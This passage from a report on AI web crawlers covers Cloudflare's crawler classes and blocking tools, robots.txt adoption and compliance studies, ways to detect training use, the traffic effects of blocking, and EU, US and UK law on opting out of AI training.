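If an operator runs a separate crawler for each purpose, a server can admit the search crawler and refuse the training crawler. The server can't do this if the operator only states the purposes on a web page. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces Cloudflare's breakdown of crawling by purpose, in which 51.8% was for training, 8.6% was for search, and 36.6% came from crawlers with mixed uses. A site owner cannot refuse one use of a mixed crawler at the server without refusing the others.

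In July 2026 Cloudflare tried to change that. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, sort AI crawling into three classes that any customer can allow or block:

- Search collects or indexes content in order to answer questions about it later.
- Agent acts for a person, usually in real time, and includes chatbots that fetch pages and AI models that operate a browser.
- Training collects content to train or fine-tune a model.

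Cloudflare's Search class is broader than AIPREF's search category because it includes building an index for a chatbot's answers. A site owner who allows Search on Cloudflare's dashboard has therefore not limited crawlers to collecting content for links and excerpts.

From 15 September, Cloudflare planned to block Training and Agent crawlers by default on new domains' pages with advertisements, and to allow Search crawlers. It would also subject a mixed crawler, one with several uses, to the strictest rule for any of those uses. Customers who had chosen to block training would therefore also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, and could drop out of search results, unless they opted out of the change. Lee and Becker urged companies to split their mixed crawlers, arguing that these force small sites to accept training in order to be found and give newer companies a reason to hide what they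 do.

Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reported in August that Cloudflare would write its customers' dashboard settings into robots.txt, and that ad-funded sites would refuse training by default. On 15 September, in *Have it both ways* (2026), Cloudflare introduced an "Accountable" label for mixed crawlers, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Its new Disallow AI Training setting keeps these crawlers available for search. Google and Apple honour training opt-outs, while Bing's support through robots.txt was still pending, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*.

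This let sites refuse AI training and still appear in Google's results. It also removed much of the pressure on Google to split its crawler. Site owners who want to appear in Google Search must once again trust Google's promise about how it uses the pages it fetches.

Sites would still have to trust companies that run separate crawlers, since sites could not see whether a company trains on its search data. Separation does make a broken promise easier to identify, because the company has said that a particular crawler does not collect for training. It can also increase traffic, since a company with three crawlers may fetch the same page three times. For a site whose main complaint is load, one crawler that obeys usage preferences would be better.

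Cloudflare can partly enforce these rules. A bot that misrepresents itself, or that Cloudflare finds abusing a site's stated limits on reuse, loses its verified status across a network that serves more than 20% of web domains, which is a serious penalty for a company that wants its crawler admitted. This also makes Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, the judge of what most crawlers are for.

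### What refusal costs everyone else

Site owners have three main ways to withhold a page from a crawler. Each also affects people and organisations that have nothing to do with AI.

| Means | Ordinary visitors | Researchers | Archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking at the network | Some mistaken blocks and extra tests | Scripts fail unless the owner or network admits them | Gaps in the record |
| Proof-of-work page | A delay, and no access without JavaScript | Simple scripts fail | May save the test instead of the page |
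| Payment request (402) | None, if only crawlers receive it | A bill or no access | A bill for every new copy |

A delivery network can refuse a request before it reaches the site's server, so blocked crawlers put almost no load on it. Corral and colleagues report that by August 2025 more than 2.5 million websites had refused AI training through Cloudflare, using either a robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages or its blocking rule. If a visitor might be a crawler, the network can set a test that a person's browser should pass.

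Mistaken blocking affects visitors who look unusual, such as those who share an address with a scraper or use an uncommon browser. It can also harm the site's owner, for example by keeping Googlebot from indexing the site. Montti (2026) relays one anecdotal complaint of this in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*. Owners should exempt robots.txt from blocking, since a "forbidden" reply to it counts as permission to crawl the whole site.

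Archives and researchers have a more lasting problem. Lee and Becker list eleven kinds of bot behaviour, from search to price scraping, but not archiving or academic research. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so a small archive has to apply for verification or ask each site owner for access. A graduate student with a script is unlikely to do either. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an individual draft, covers bots that need to prove something about themselves without giving a name.

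A proof-of-work page makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it shows the content. Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in 2025, made such pages common on open-source project sites. The server sends a random string, and the browser tries numbers until it finds one that, when combined with the string and hashed, gives a result starting with a set number of zeros. If the result must start with four zeros in hexadecimal, the browser needs 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average, while the server needs to compute only one hash to check the answer.

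Suppose an old phone makes 20,000 attempts a second and a processor in a data centre makes 2 million. The phone's owner waits about three seconds. A company that had to solve a puzzle for each of 5 million pages would need about 45 hours on one processor, which would cost about $2 at four cents an hour. Requiring a fifth zero raises the company's bill to about $29 and the phone's wait to 52 seconds. The puzzle is therefore a greater burden on a poor reader than on a rich company. Its main practical effect is to block simple programs that cannot run the page's code, including many feed readers, research scripts and archive crawlers as well as scrapers.

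The third option uses status code 402, "Payment Required", which HTTP has reserved since the 1990s without defining how anyone would pay. Cloudflare's Pay-Per-Crawl marketplace, launched in July 2025, gives it a use. A crawler that asks for a page receives a reply such as:

```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.002
```

If the operator accepts the price, its crawler repeats the request with a header confirming this. Cloudflare then serves the page, bills the operator and pays the site. Unlike a price in an RSL file, this price takes effect immediately.

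At this price, a million pages cost $2,000. An AI company would hardly notice the expense, but an archive that made a new copy every month would owe one site $24,000 a year. The site's owner can exempt archives, but must identify each one.

Payment also depends on identification, since Cloudflare cannot bill a crawler it does not recognise, and a false name would send the bill to someone else. Operators therefore have a practical reason to sign their requests. Because the charge is for fetching the page, a company that has paid could use it for search, grounding and training unless the site's terms or a contract limit its use. The owner still needs a way to state which of these uses the price covers.

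## What sites declare and what crawlers do

Most websites state no preference about AI. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues worked out which rules applied on 569 startup websites and found that 467 (82.1%) did not name any AI crawler. The company Maango crawled 999,316 domains in February 2026 and found that nine in ten had no machine-readable policy on AI agents, according to *Study of 1M Domains Finds 90% Have Zero AI Agent Permissions Policy*. Large sites and publishers behave quite differently, so any figure for "the web" depends on the sites sampled.

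### Sites that block AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the usual baseline, audited 14,000 domains whose pages had gone into AI training collections. In the year to April 2024, robots.txt restrictions spread to about 5% of the text in three large collections, and to more than 25% of the text from their most important domains. Site owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than any other developer's.

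By August 2024, 35.7% of the 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot, up from 5% when OpenAI published the crawler's name a year earlier, according to Rijo. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found rules for GPTBot on only about 21% of the top 1,000 in July 2025. The two counts come from different data, so the lower figure is poor evidence of a decline.

Liu and colleagues followed about 50,000 popular domains and found that just over 10% disallowed AI crawlers by name. They also found that 484 domains had removed an explicit restriction on GPTBot by October 2024. Many of these belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, which suggests that those publishers had used the restriction as a bargaining position.

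How a survey treats unreadable robots.txt files can change its result by half. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026, first reported that 25.2% blocked GPTBot, then revised the figure to 16.8% four days later using the same data. The first figure counted 715 sites that refused requests for robots.txt as blocking all crawlers, whereas RFC 9309 treats such a refusal as a missing file. Owners of sites whose firewalls block unknown robots may well not want AI crawlers either, but they haven't declared that preference.

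The table sets that restated count beside those of Mehri and colleagues and IPTC.

| Sample | Date | Block GPTBot (training) | Block OAI-SearchBot (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 569 startups | 7 October 2026 | 1.9% | At most 0.5% |
| 6,368 of the top 10,000 sites | 25 November 2026 | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| About 500 publishers | Live count, undated | 38.1% | 20.0% |

Owners in all three samples refuse training more readily than search. Publishers also tend to block either no crawlers or many. Of those IPTC checked, half block none of the 63 crawler names it tracks, and a quarter block at least 21. About one in ten disallow an Internet Archive crawler. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that roughly 75% of the 30 large news sites they followed blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers.

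A site can name a crawler without blocking it. Of the startups, 98 named GPTBot, but only 11 blocked it from any of the six ordinary pages that Mehri and colleagues checked. They sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, and they sampled companies that want customers to find them, which suits that business.

Some sites also block AI crawlers without naming them. Zyte, a web scraping company, found valid robots.txt files on 8,419 of 11,100 popular landing pages, and its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) puts the share that name specific bots at 30.7%. But Andrews, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports that nearly four in ten top sites are closed to well-behaved AI crawlers. If both figures describe the same sites, some of them must be relying on a wildcard group, which the owner may have written before AI crawlers existed.

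Few owners who block AI crawlers also block those that supply search results as well. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites used Cloudflare's tool to block crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as used it to block Googlebot, according to Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*. Only 1.2% of IPTC's publishers disallow bingbot. This is more likely because owners need to stay in the search results than because they are content with what Google and Microsoft do.

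### The newer formats are rare

Content Signals, a robots.txt line that Cloudflare introduced in 2025, is the most widely used of the newer formats. It appears on 26 of the 569 startup sites (4.6%) and 4.2% of IPTC's publisher sites. Cloudflare writes the line for millions of customers, but only one startup's file contained the markers that Cloudflare puts around its managed section, so the others probably got the line from another template or added it themselves. Thunderbit (2026), a vendor's count from May, found Cloudflare's robots.txt template in 4.5% of the readable files among the top 10,000 sites.

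Few sites use the other formats. Nine of IPTC's publishers have the TDM Reservation Protocol's file, and two use Really Simple Licensing. Liu and colleagues found the noai tag on 17 of the top 10,000 sites in 2024. None of these counts includes AIPREF's Content-Usage line or the shared training token, so there is no adoption figure for either.

### Owners who cannot edit the file

Liu and colleagues surveyed 182 professional artists, recruited through social and professional networks. Over 96% wanted a tool that would keep AI crawlers off their sites, but more than 60% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 73% of this group said they would probably use it. Only a quarter of all the artists thought AI companies were likely to obey it.

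Of the 33 artists who had a personal website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it. Their most common reason was not knowing how, and seven said they had no control over the file.

The team then examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that over 78% sat on one of eight hosting services. It opened accounts with all eight:

| Service | Share of artists' sites | Control over AI crawlers in robots.txt | Sites that disallow them |
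|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | One switch | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | None | 0% |
| Wix, paid | 9.3% | Full editing | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | None | 0% |
| Wix, free | 3.5% | None | 0% |
| Weebly | 3.1% | None | 0% |
| Shopify | 1.7% | None | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | None, but refuses by default | 100% |

None of the 110 artists on paid Wix plans had edited robots.txt, and the researchers found the interface confusing when they tried to. Squarespace's switch was easy to use, but the text beside it didn't mention robots.txt or list the crawlers it covered. It said that sites "won't be scanned to train AI models", which a request in robots.txt can't guarantee.

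These artists are not typical site owners, and the services may have changed their settings since 2024. But the table shows how much the host's default matters. All of Carbonmade's customers refuse GPTBot and CCBot by default, while all of ArtStation's state no preference, including those who object strongly. If AI companies treat a missing preference as permission, a host that leaves robots.txt blank in effect gives permission on its customers' behalf.

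### Training crawlers

Liu and colleagues also used their own servers to test whether crawlers obey robots.txt. One file disallowed every crawler through the wildcard group, and another disallowed each AI crawler by name. The researchers could not trigger the crawlers that gather data, so they waited two months, during which seven visited. Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot obeyed. Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, fetched pages at first and later stopped, which is consistent with it using an outdated copy of the file. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and fetched the pages anyway.

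Seven crawlers are too few to generalise from, and the team saw only crawlers that identified themselves. But violations were easy to recognise because the server disallowed everything, so any page fetch was a violation unless the crawler's copy of robots.txt was out of date.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and others (2025) varied the robots.txt files on their own institution's servers and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Mehri and colleagues note that compliance depended on the kind of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. Bots that collect data for search marketing complied best, while AI data scrapers and AI assistants were in the middle.

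Some of the apparent disobedience came from impostors using the names of well-behaved bots, which makes honest operators look worse than they are. The study covered only self-declared bots, so operators whose scrapers pose as browsers can look better than they are, because that traffic isn't counted under any named bot.

### Search crawlers

The evidence on search crawlers is limited and mixed. Liu and colleagues classify Amazonbot and Applebot as AI search crawlers, and both obeyed robots.txt. OAI-SearchBot and PerplexityBot never visited the researchers' servers. In the experiment by Kim and others, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

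A search company has a strong reason to obey a site's rules, because a site that catches it misbehaving can block it. But Kim and others counted any bot that called itself a search crawler, and a search engine's name is an obvious one to fake because site owners rarely block it. Repeating the experiment and checking each bot's IP address would show how much of the result is due to impostors.

### Fetchers that act for a user

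A researcher can test an AI assistant's fetcher on demand by asking the assistant to open a page. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that the fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both obeyed robots.txt. They also tested third-party apps in OpenAI's store and found 85 that could read web pages, which they traced to 24 services. Two of these services obeyed robots.txt, one tried to read the file but had a bug, and 21 never requested it.

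OpenAI has since withdrawn its promise for ChatGPT-User. TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers, found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached addresses those sites had disallowed in the first half of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 15% refers to requests or to individual agents. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

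TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the crawler's operator has promised. Its count is a fair measure of whether crawlers follow sites' rules, but a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. For example, a ChatGPT-User fetch of a disallowed page goes against the site owner's wishes but is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, while the same fetch by Claude-User would break Anthropic's promise.

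Few sites name the newer fetchers in robots.txt. Only 9% of European sites in the data disallow Claude-User, against 26% in North America. PPC Land (2026) points out that a bypass can't be recorded for a fetcher that no site has disallowed, so a low count may reflect the fetcher's obscurity rather than its compliance.

TollBit's sample covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. At the median European site, bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often as at the median North American one. TollBit also found four times as many AI scrapes per site in Europe, but data from Cloudflare and the security company DataDome do not show a consistent gap. A researcher at the news media association INMA suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain part of the gap it found.

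### Figures from companies that sell bot tools

According to TollBit's earlier reports, a rising share of AI requests bypassed robots.txt. The first two figures below are from TollBit (2025), the third is from Digiday, and the last is the European figure.

| Period | Requests counted | Share that bypassed robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | All AI bots | 3.3% |
| April to June 2025 | All AI bots | 13.26% |
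| October to December 2025 | All AI bots | 30% (42% for ChatGPT-User) |
| January to June 2026 | Page fetchers on European sites | About 15% |

The last row covers a different group of bots and sites, so it doesn't mean that bypassing halved. The large rise before it doesn't show that crawlers became less compliant, because the bypass rate also goes up when publishers add a rule against a fetcher that never followed robots.txt.

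A rival, Known Agents, reports a figure that looks far better. Its *The Agentic Web Index*, an undated live page covering more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. That rate covers all bots, including search engines and marketing crawlers, and AI assistants account for only 3.8% of the bot traffic. The rate may also count visits to pages that no rule closed. If so, a site that bars bots from one folder and receives 985 requests for open pages and 15 for the folder would show 98.5% compliance, even though bots ignored its only rule 15 times.

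The two companies' figures differ, and so do their commercial interests. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, which is worth more if robots.txt fails, while Known Agents benefits if robots.txt works, because it sells a service that keeps the file up to date.

In November 2026, ScalePost, which sells AI visibility services, said that the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made about 1 billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, as Abu-Fadel reports. Only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt, but that is still 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 per property per day. This is plenty, since a crawler may reuse its copy of the file for a day. However, these figures are averages, so there could still be a crawler that never requests the file.

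### What a server log can prove

All these companies work from records like this one:

```
203.0.113.7 [12/Nov/2026:09:14:02 +0000]
"GET /articles/storm.html" 200 81920 "GPTBot/1.3"
```

A program at that address calling itself GPTBot requested the storm article and received about 80 kilobytes. The site owner can check the address against OpenAI's published ranges and the page against the robots.txt rules in force that day. If the address matches and robots.txt had barred GPTBot from the page for more than a day, the log is good evidence that OpenAI's crawler broke the rule.

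A server log records that a page was sent, but not what the recipient does with it. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), itself a study of server logs, notes that earlier work measured whether bots fetch pages or have permission to, not what a fetch leads to. OpenAI might train on an article, index it, show it to one user or delete it, and the log would look the same. The log also omits any copy that the company gets from Common Crawl or a scraper.

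Every test so far of whether crawlers obey has looked for a fetch that should not have happened, so these tests can't check whether companies follow preferences about how content is used. The shared training token, like Google-Extended, doesn't stop a fetch, so site owners will see no difference in their logs when the four companies switch on support for it.

### Could anyone detect the use?

Grounding is the easiest use to detect because the result is visible. An owner can publish an invented fact on a new page, ask a chatbot about it and see whether the answer repeats it. Cloudflare's test of Perplexity worked similarly. Such tests are harder to interpret when the company may be using a copy it fetched before the owner refused. TollBit's 2025 tests suggest that Claude reused stored pages for at least 16 days, ChatGPT for 30 minutes and Gemini for 15 minutes.

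Training is much harder to detect. Models have sometimes reproduced text from sites that disallowed their developers' crawlers, but the developers may have licensed the text, found a copy elsewhere or collected it before the rule existed.

An owner could rule out most of these explanations by planting a unique sentence on a page that has carried a training opt-out since it was published. If a model with no web access later completes the sentence, a developer has almost certainly trained on a copy of the page. The owner still wouldn't know whether the developer fetched the page directly or got it from a scraper that discarded the opt-out. If the model can't complete the sentence, the test is inconclusive, because models reproduce little of their training data word for word, and what they do reproduce is mostly passages that occur many times.

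Some uses leave no outward trace. A ranking model outputs only an order of results, so nobody outside the company can tell which pages it was trained on. Outsiders also cannot tell which articles staff have run through a language model for internal analysis.

Only a company's own records could settle such cases. Audits are outside AIPREF's charter, so a site that states "train-ai=n" has to rely on the company's word unless it can get the records some other way.

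### What blocking costs a publisher

Zhao and Berman's study, revised in April 2026, is the main attempt to measure how refusing AI crawlers affects a site's traffic. It covers 30 large news sites, 24 of which added a rule against an AI crawler, mostly in mid to late 2023. The analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews and news sites' search traffic began to fall.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in visits at publishers that blocked AI crawlers with the change at similar sites that didn't. If a publisher's weekly visits fall from 100 million to 96 million after it blocks, while visits to similar sites rise from 100 million to 103 million, the estimated effect of blocking is a drop of seven percentage points. The method makes this estimate for each group of publishers that blocked in the same week and averages the results.

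Zhao and Berman estimate a loss of about 7% in the six weeks after blocking, with three sources of traffic data:

| Traffic data | Estimated effect (log points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, all visits | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 |
| Semrush, all visits | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 |
| Comscore, a panel of US households | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 |

The Comscore panel records only people, so it would show no loss if blocking had merely removed bots from the count. Its estimate is similar to the others, but the interval includes zero, and a second method applied to the same panel puts the loss at under 2%.

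The comparison is valid only if traffic to blockers and non-blockers would otherwise have followed the same trend. Zhao and Berman found that the two groups' traffic moved together for 24 weeks before blocking, and that a recent drop in visits did not predict that a publisher would block. When they assigned false blocking dates at random, 50 times in each of three designs, the estimates centred on zero. Nineteen of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in robots.txt around the time they blocked, and the other five made only minor changes.

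These checks make coincidence less likely but don't rule it out. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked AI crawlers, so as more publishers added rules, the comparison depended on only a few sites. A publisher that blocked AI crawlers may also have tightened its paywall or firewall in the same month, and robots.txt wouldn't necessarily show either change. The estimated loss is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and the study finds no clear effect on publishers outside the top 50.

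The proposed explanation also doesn't fit the timing well. Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer readers remembered to visit them. But a Disallow rule removes nothing from a model that has already been trained, and six weeks is a short time for readers' habits to change. Lost clicks from AI apps can't account for 7% either. Even in the first half of 2026, these apps supplied only 0.16% of external referrals to North American sites and 0.05% to European ones in TollBit's data. PPC Land adds that AI systems still cite blocked sites as sources.

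The study therefore gives a large publisher some reason to expect a short-term loss, but only weak evidence that the rule itself causes it. Because the study counts a rule against any AI crawler as the same event, it doesn't show what happens when a publisher blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot, the choice that separate crawler names were meant to offer. A media group with dozens of similar sites could find out by blocking training crawlers on a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two halves' traffic over a year.

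## What the law requires

A refusal in robots.txt is legally binding only where the law attaches a consequence to ignoring it. In the EU, a valid refusal removes a company's legal permission to copy a page for analysis. US law has so far given robots.txt much less force. The UK has used competition law to require one company, Google, to let websites opt out of its AI features while staying in its search results.

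### The EU's rights reservation

Copying a work to analyse it normally requires the copyright holder's consent. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive removes that requirement for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Anyone may mine works they can lawfully access, even for profit, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

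The permission doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. A company then needs a licence or another exception. Without a reservation, the company may go ahead. EU law therefore sets the default that AIPREF's vocabulary leaves to each recipient.

Rightholders can't opt out of Article 3, a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. If a publisher writes "train-ai=n", a European university may still mine its pages for research, provided it has lawful access to them.

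The directive predates today's chatbots, and it is not settled whether Article 4 covers training them. The European Commission (2026) assumes that it does. In a July reply to the European Parliament, it cited a recital of the AI Act under which providers of general-purpose models need authorisation to mine works whose owners have opted out. It also noted that the EU Court of Justice had not yet ruled.

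In *Like Company v Google*, the case before the Court, a Hungarian news publisher sued after Google's chatbot summarised one of its articles. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot counts as reproducing the works it learns from, whether Article 4 permits this, and whether a chatbot's answer that partly matches an article infringes the publisher's rights.

If the Court rules that Article 4 does not cover training, AI companies will need permission even from sites that have never mentioned AI, and opting out will matter much less. If Article 4 does cover training, a site's protection depends on whether its reservation is valid. Grounding, where a chatbot copies a page to answer one reader's question, may not count as mining. In that case, Article 4 gives the company no permission and the site has nothing to opt out of.

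### What courts accept as machine-readable

The best-known ruling concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German nonprofit, downloaded it in 2021 from a stock agency whose terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated downloading. LAION was building a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, and used a trained model to check whether each caption matched its image.

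A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It suggested in passing that the agency's plain-text terms might count as machine-readable, because language models can understand ordinary text. On 10 December 2025, the appeal court disagreed with that suggestion. According to ECIJA's *Germany*, a law firm's summary, it held that a plain-text clause was not enough in 2021, and that Kneschke had to prove software could have detected and processed the reservation automatically at the time of the download. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* sums this up as a requirement that reservations be machine-actionable.

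In 2021, an ordinary crawler could follow the robots.txt rule "Disallow: /", but it could not interpret the sentence "automated downloading is prohibited" as applying to it, even though any program can copy that text.

The ruling may not settle the question. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* notes that LAION had already won under the research exception, and that the judges apparently added their view of the opt-out to make the judgment harder to overturn. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. That court could decide it without addressing opt-outs.

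Danish judges have disagreed over a similar refusal. BoligPortal, a housing site, prohibited scraping in a data and privacy policy linked from the bottom of its front page. A court granted a preliminary injunction against ReData, reasoning that both people and programs could read the policy because it was in the site's HTML. The Eastern High Court overturned the injunction on 12 May 2026, and an appeal is pending (Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*).

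A Dutch case shows how a robots.txt file can also fail to reserve a publisher's rights. The news publishers DPG Media and Mediahuis sued HowardsHome, which showed headlines and short extracts from their articles. HowardsHome argued that the publishers' robots.txt files excluded only certain AI bots and so did not reserve rights against its service. On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam court found that the publishers had not sufficiently substantiated an express reservation, according to CMS's *DPG Media B.V., Mediahuis Nederland B.V., Mediahuis NRC B.V. v Knowledge Exchange*. The court dismissed their copyright claims mainly because the extracts fell under an exception for quotation and press reviews.

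| Case | How the site had refused | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v LAION | Plain-language terms | Not machine-readable in 2021 |
| BoligPortal v ReData | Policy text in the page's HTML | Not machine-readable |
| DPG Media v HowardsHome | robots.txt rules for certain AI bots | Reservation not sufficiently substantiated |

These cases do not test the formats that name a use. Of those, the TDM Reservation Protocol fits Article 4 best, because it was written for Article 4 reservations and "tdm-reservation: 1" covers all mining. A general "Disallow: /" is easy for a machine to follow, but the owner may have written it to save bandwidth, so a company could argue that it doesn't expressly reserve mining. AIPREF's "train-ai=n" is express, but it doesn't reserve any non-generative mining.

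Under the Hamburg court's approach, the same sentence in a site's terms can also gain legal effect over time. Language models can now interpret a site's terms, and a recital of the directive lists terms and conditions among the possible machine-readable means. A photographer whose picture somebody copied in 2026 therefore has a better argument than Kneschke had. Relying on that argument would still be risky when one line in robots.txt is available.

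### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

To enforce a reservation under copyright law, a rightholder has to sue and show that the company copied the work, which a server log may not reveal. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can check. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. A recital extends this duty to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it.

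The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement is four months old and does not yet cover many models that companies trained before publishers knew about opt-outs.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and later versions of the standard that the IETF shows to be workable. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically mature, widely used by rightholders and agreed through discussions at EU level. Meta declined to sign, but Cooper writes that most of the largest American and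 European model companies have signed, and that work on the Code helped prompt the IETF to set up AIPREF.

Once the IETF approves Content-Usage, there would be a strong case that this promise covers it, because it extends robots.txt. There is no such case yet for the shared training token, because no standards body has adopted Kelley's draft. The token would have to qualify through wide use and agreement. The four companies that announced it have signed the Code, but for now their duty to follow the token comes from their own announcements.

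The Code also encourages, but does not require, signatories that run search engines to make sure that respecting a site's refusal of AI training doesn't harm its place in their index. This provision doesn't cover grounding.

To settle which opt-out protocols count, the Commission ran a consultation from 1 December 2025 (Inside Privacy's *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions*) to 9 January 2026, and planned to publish a list (Digital Policy Alert's *Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*). Besides robots.txt, the candidates include the TDM Reservation Protocol and the IPTC and PLUS metadata for images. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary of the results by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and that rightsholders disagreed strongly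 with one another. It describes an EU-recognised set of protocols as the final goal, so publishers still have to guess which formats will be recognised.

### Why robots.txt is not a lock in US law

US copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). Whether a company may train on a page without permission depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Publishers have therefore looked for other laws that might give robots.txt some legal force.

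The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI did this when its crawlers ignored robots.txt. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed that claim and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A crawler needs no password or key to get past robots.txt. RFC 9309 supports the judge's view, as it states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

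The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it, and it left Ziff Davis's claim for direct copyright infringement in place. But its reasoning would also apply to Content-Usage and the shared token, which likewise express requests without enforcing them. A login, a network block or a puzzle that a visitor has to solve comes much closer to controlling access. Reddit's October 2025 suit against Perplexity and three scraping companies relies on this kind of barrier, alleging that the scrapers got round the system Google uses to keep bots out of its search results.

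A site can also prohibit scraping by contract, through its terms of use, but it has to show that the crawler's operator agreed to them, which is hard when the terms are behind a link at the bottom of a page. In 2024 a California judge ruled against Meta in its suit against the data company Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not cover scraping public pages while logged out. Another judge dismissed X's complaint against the same company that year, largely because X was using contract and other state-law claims to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

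Content Signals is meant to solve the problem of agreement by stating in robots.txt that its terms are a condition of access. A crawler that requests the file receives those terms, so its operator can hardly claim not to know about them. But fetching a page may not count as accepting a contract. Even if it does, the contract binds only the parties to it, not someone who gets the page from an archive. Terms are most useful where a company needs an account or pays for access, because it has to agree to them before it gets the content.

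### One crawler as a competition problem

A publisher can block GPTBot and stay in Google's results, but it would lose most of its search traffic if it blocked Googlebot, which serves both search and AI Overviews. OpenAI may have to pay for content that Google gets because publishers need to be in its search results.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated this as a problem of market power. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets it set rules for the company. It imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026. CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives the reasons: publishers had too little choice over Google's use of their search content in generative AI, knew too little about that use, and were often poorly credited. The CMA also wanted fairer competition between Google and AI companies that have no search engine to collect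 content for them.

The binding text, CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, requires Google to:

- let publishers withhold search content from both training and grounding, in its search features and in products such as Gemini
- offer the control over grounding in search for single directories and single pages
- give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI features
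- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and link to them
- not penalise publishers that opt out, for example by ranking them lower
- not get round a refusal by acquiring the content elsewhere

Most of this took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 for the page-level control. The requirement covers what people in the UK see, but a publisher anywhere can use it. It runs until October 2030.

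The CMA could have made Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, but it judged that this would work about as well as better controls and cost more. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so a second crawler of that size would slightly increase the load on a great many sites. Separate crawlers would also not remove the need to check what Google does internally, because the company could still pass pages between systems. Publishers replied that separate crawlers would give them useful data, and two said the extra load would not be a great burden. Both sides have a point, but the CMA's argument about monitoring is hard to answer, because server logs don't record how a page is used.

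### Google's control for AI features

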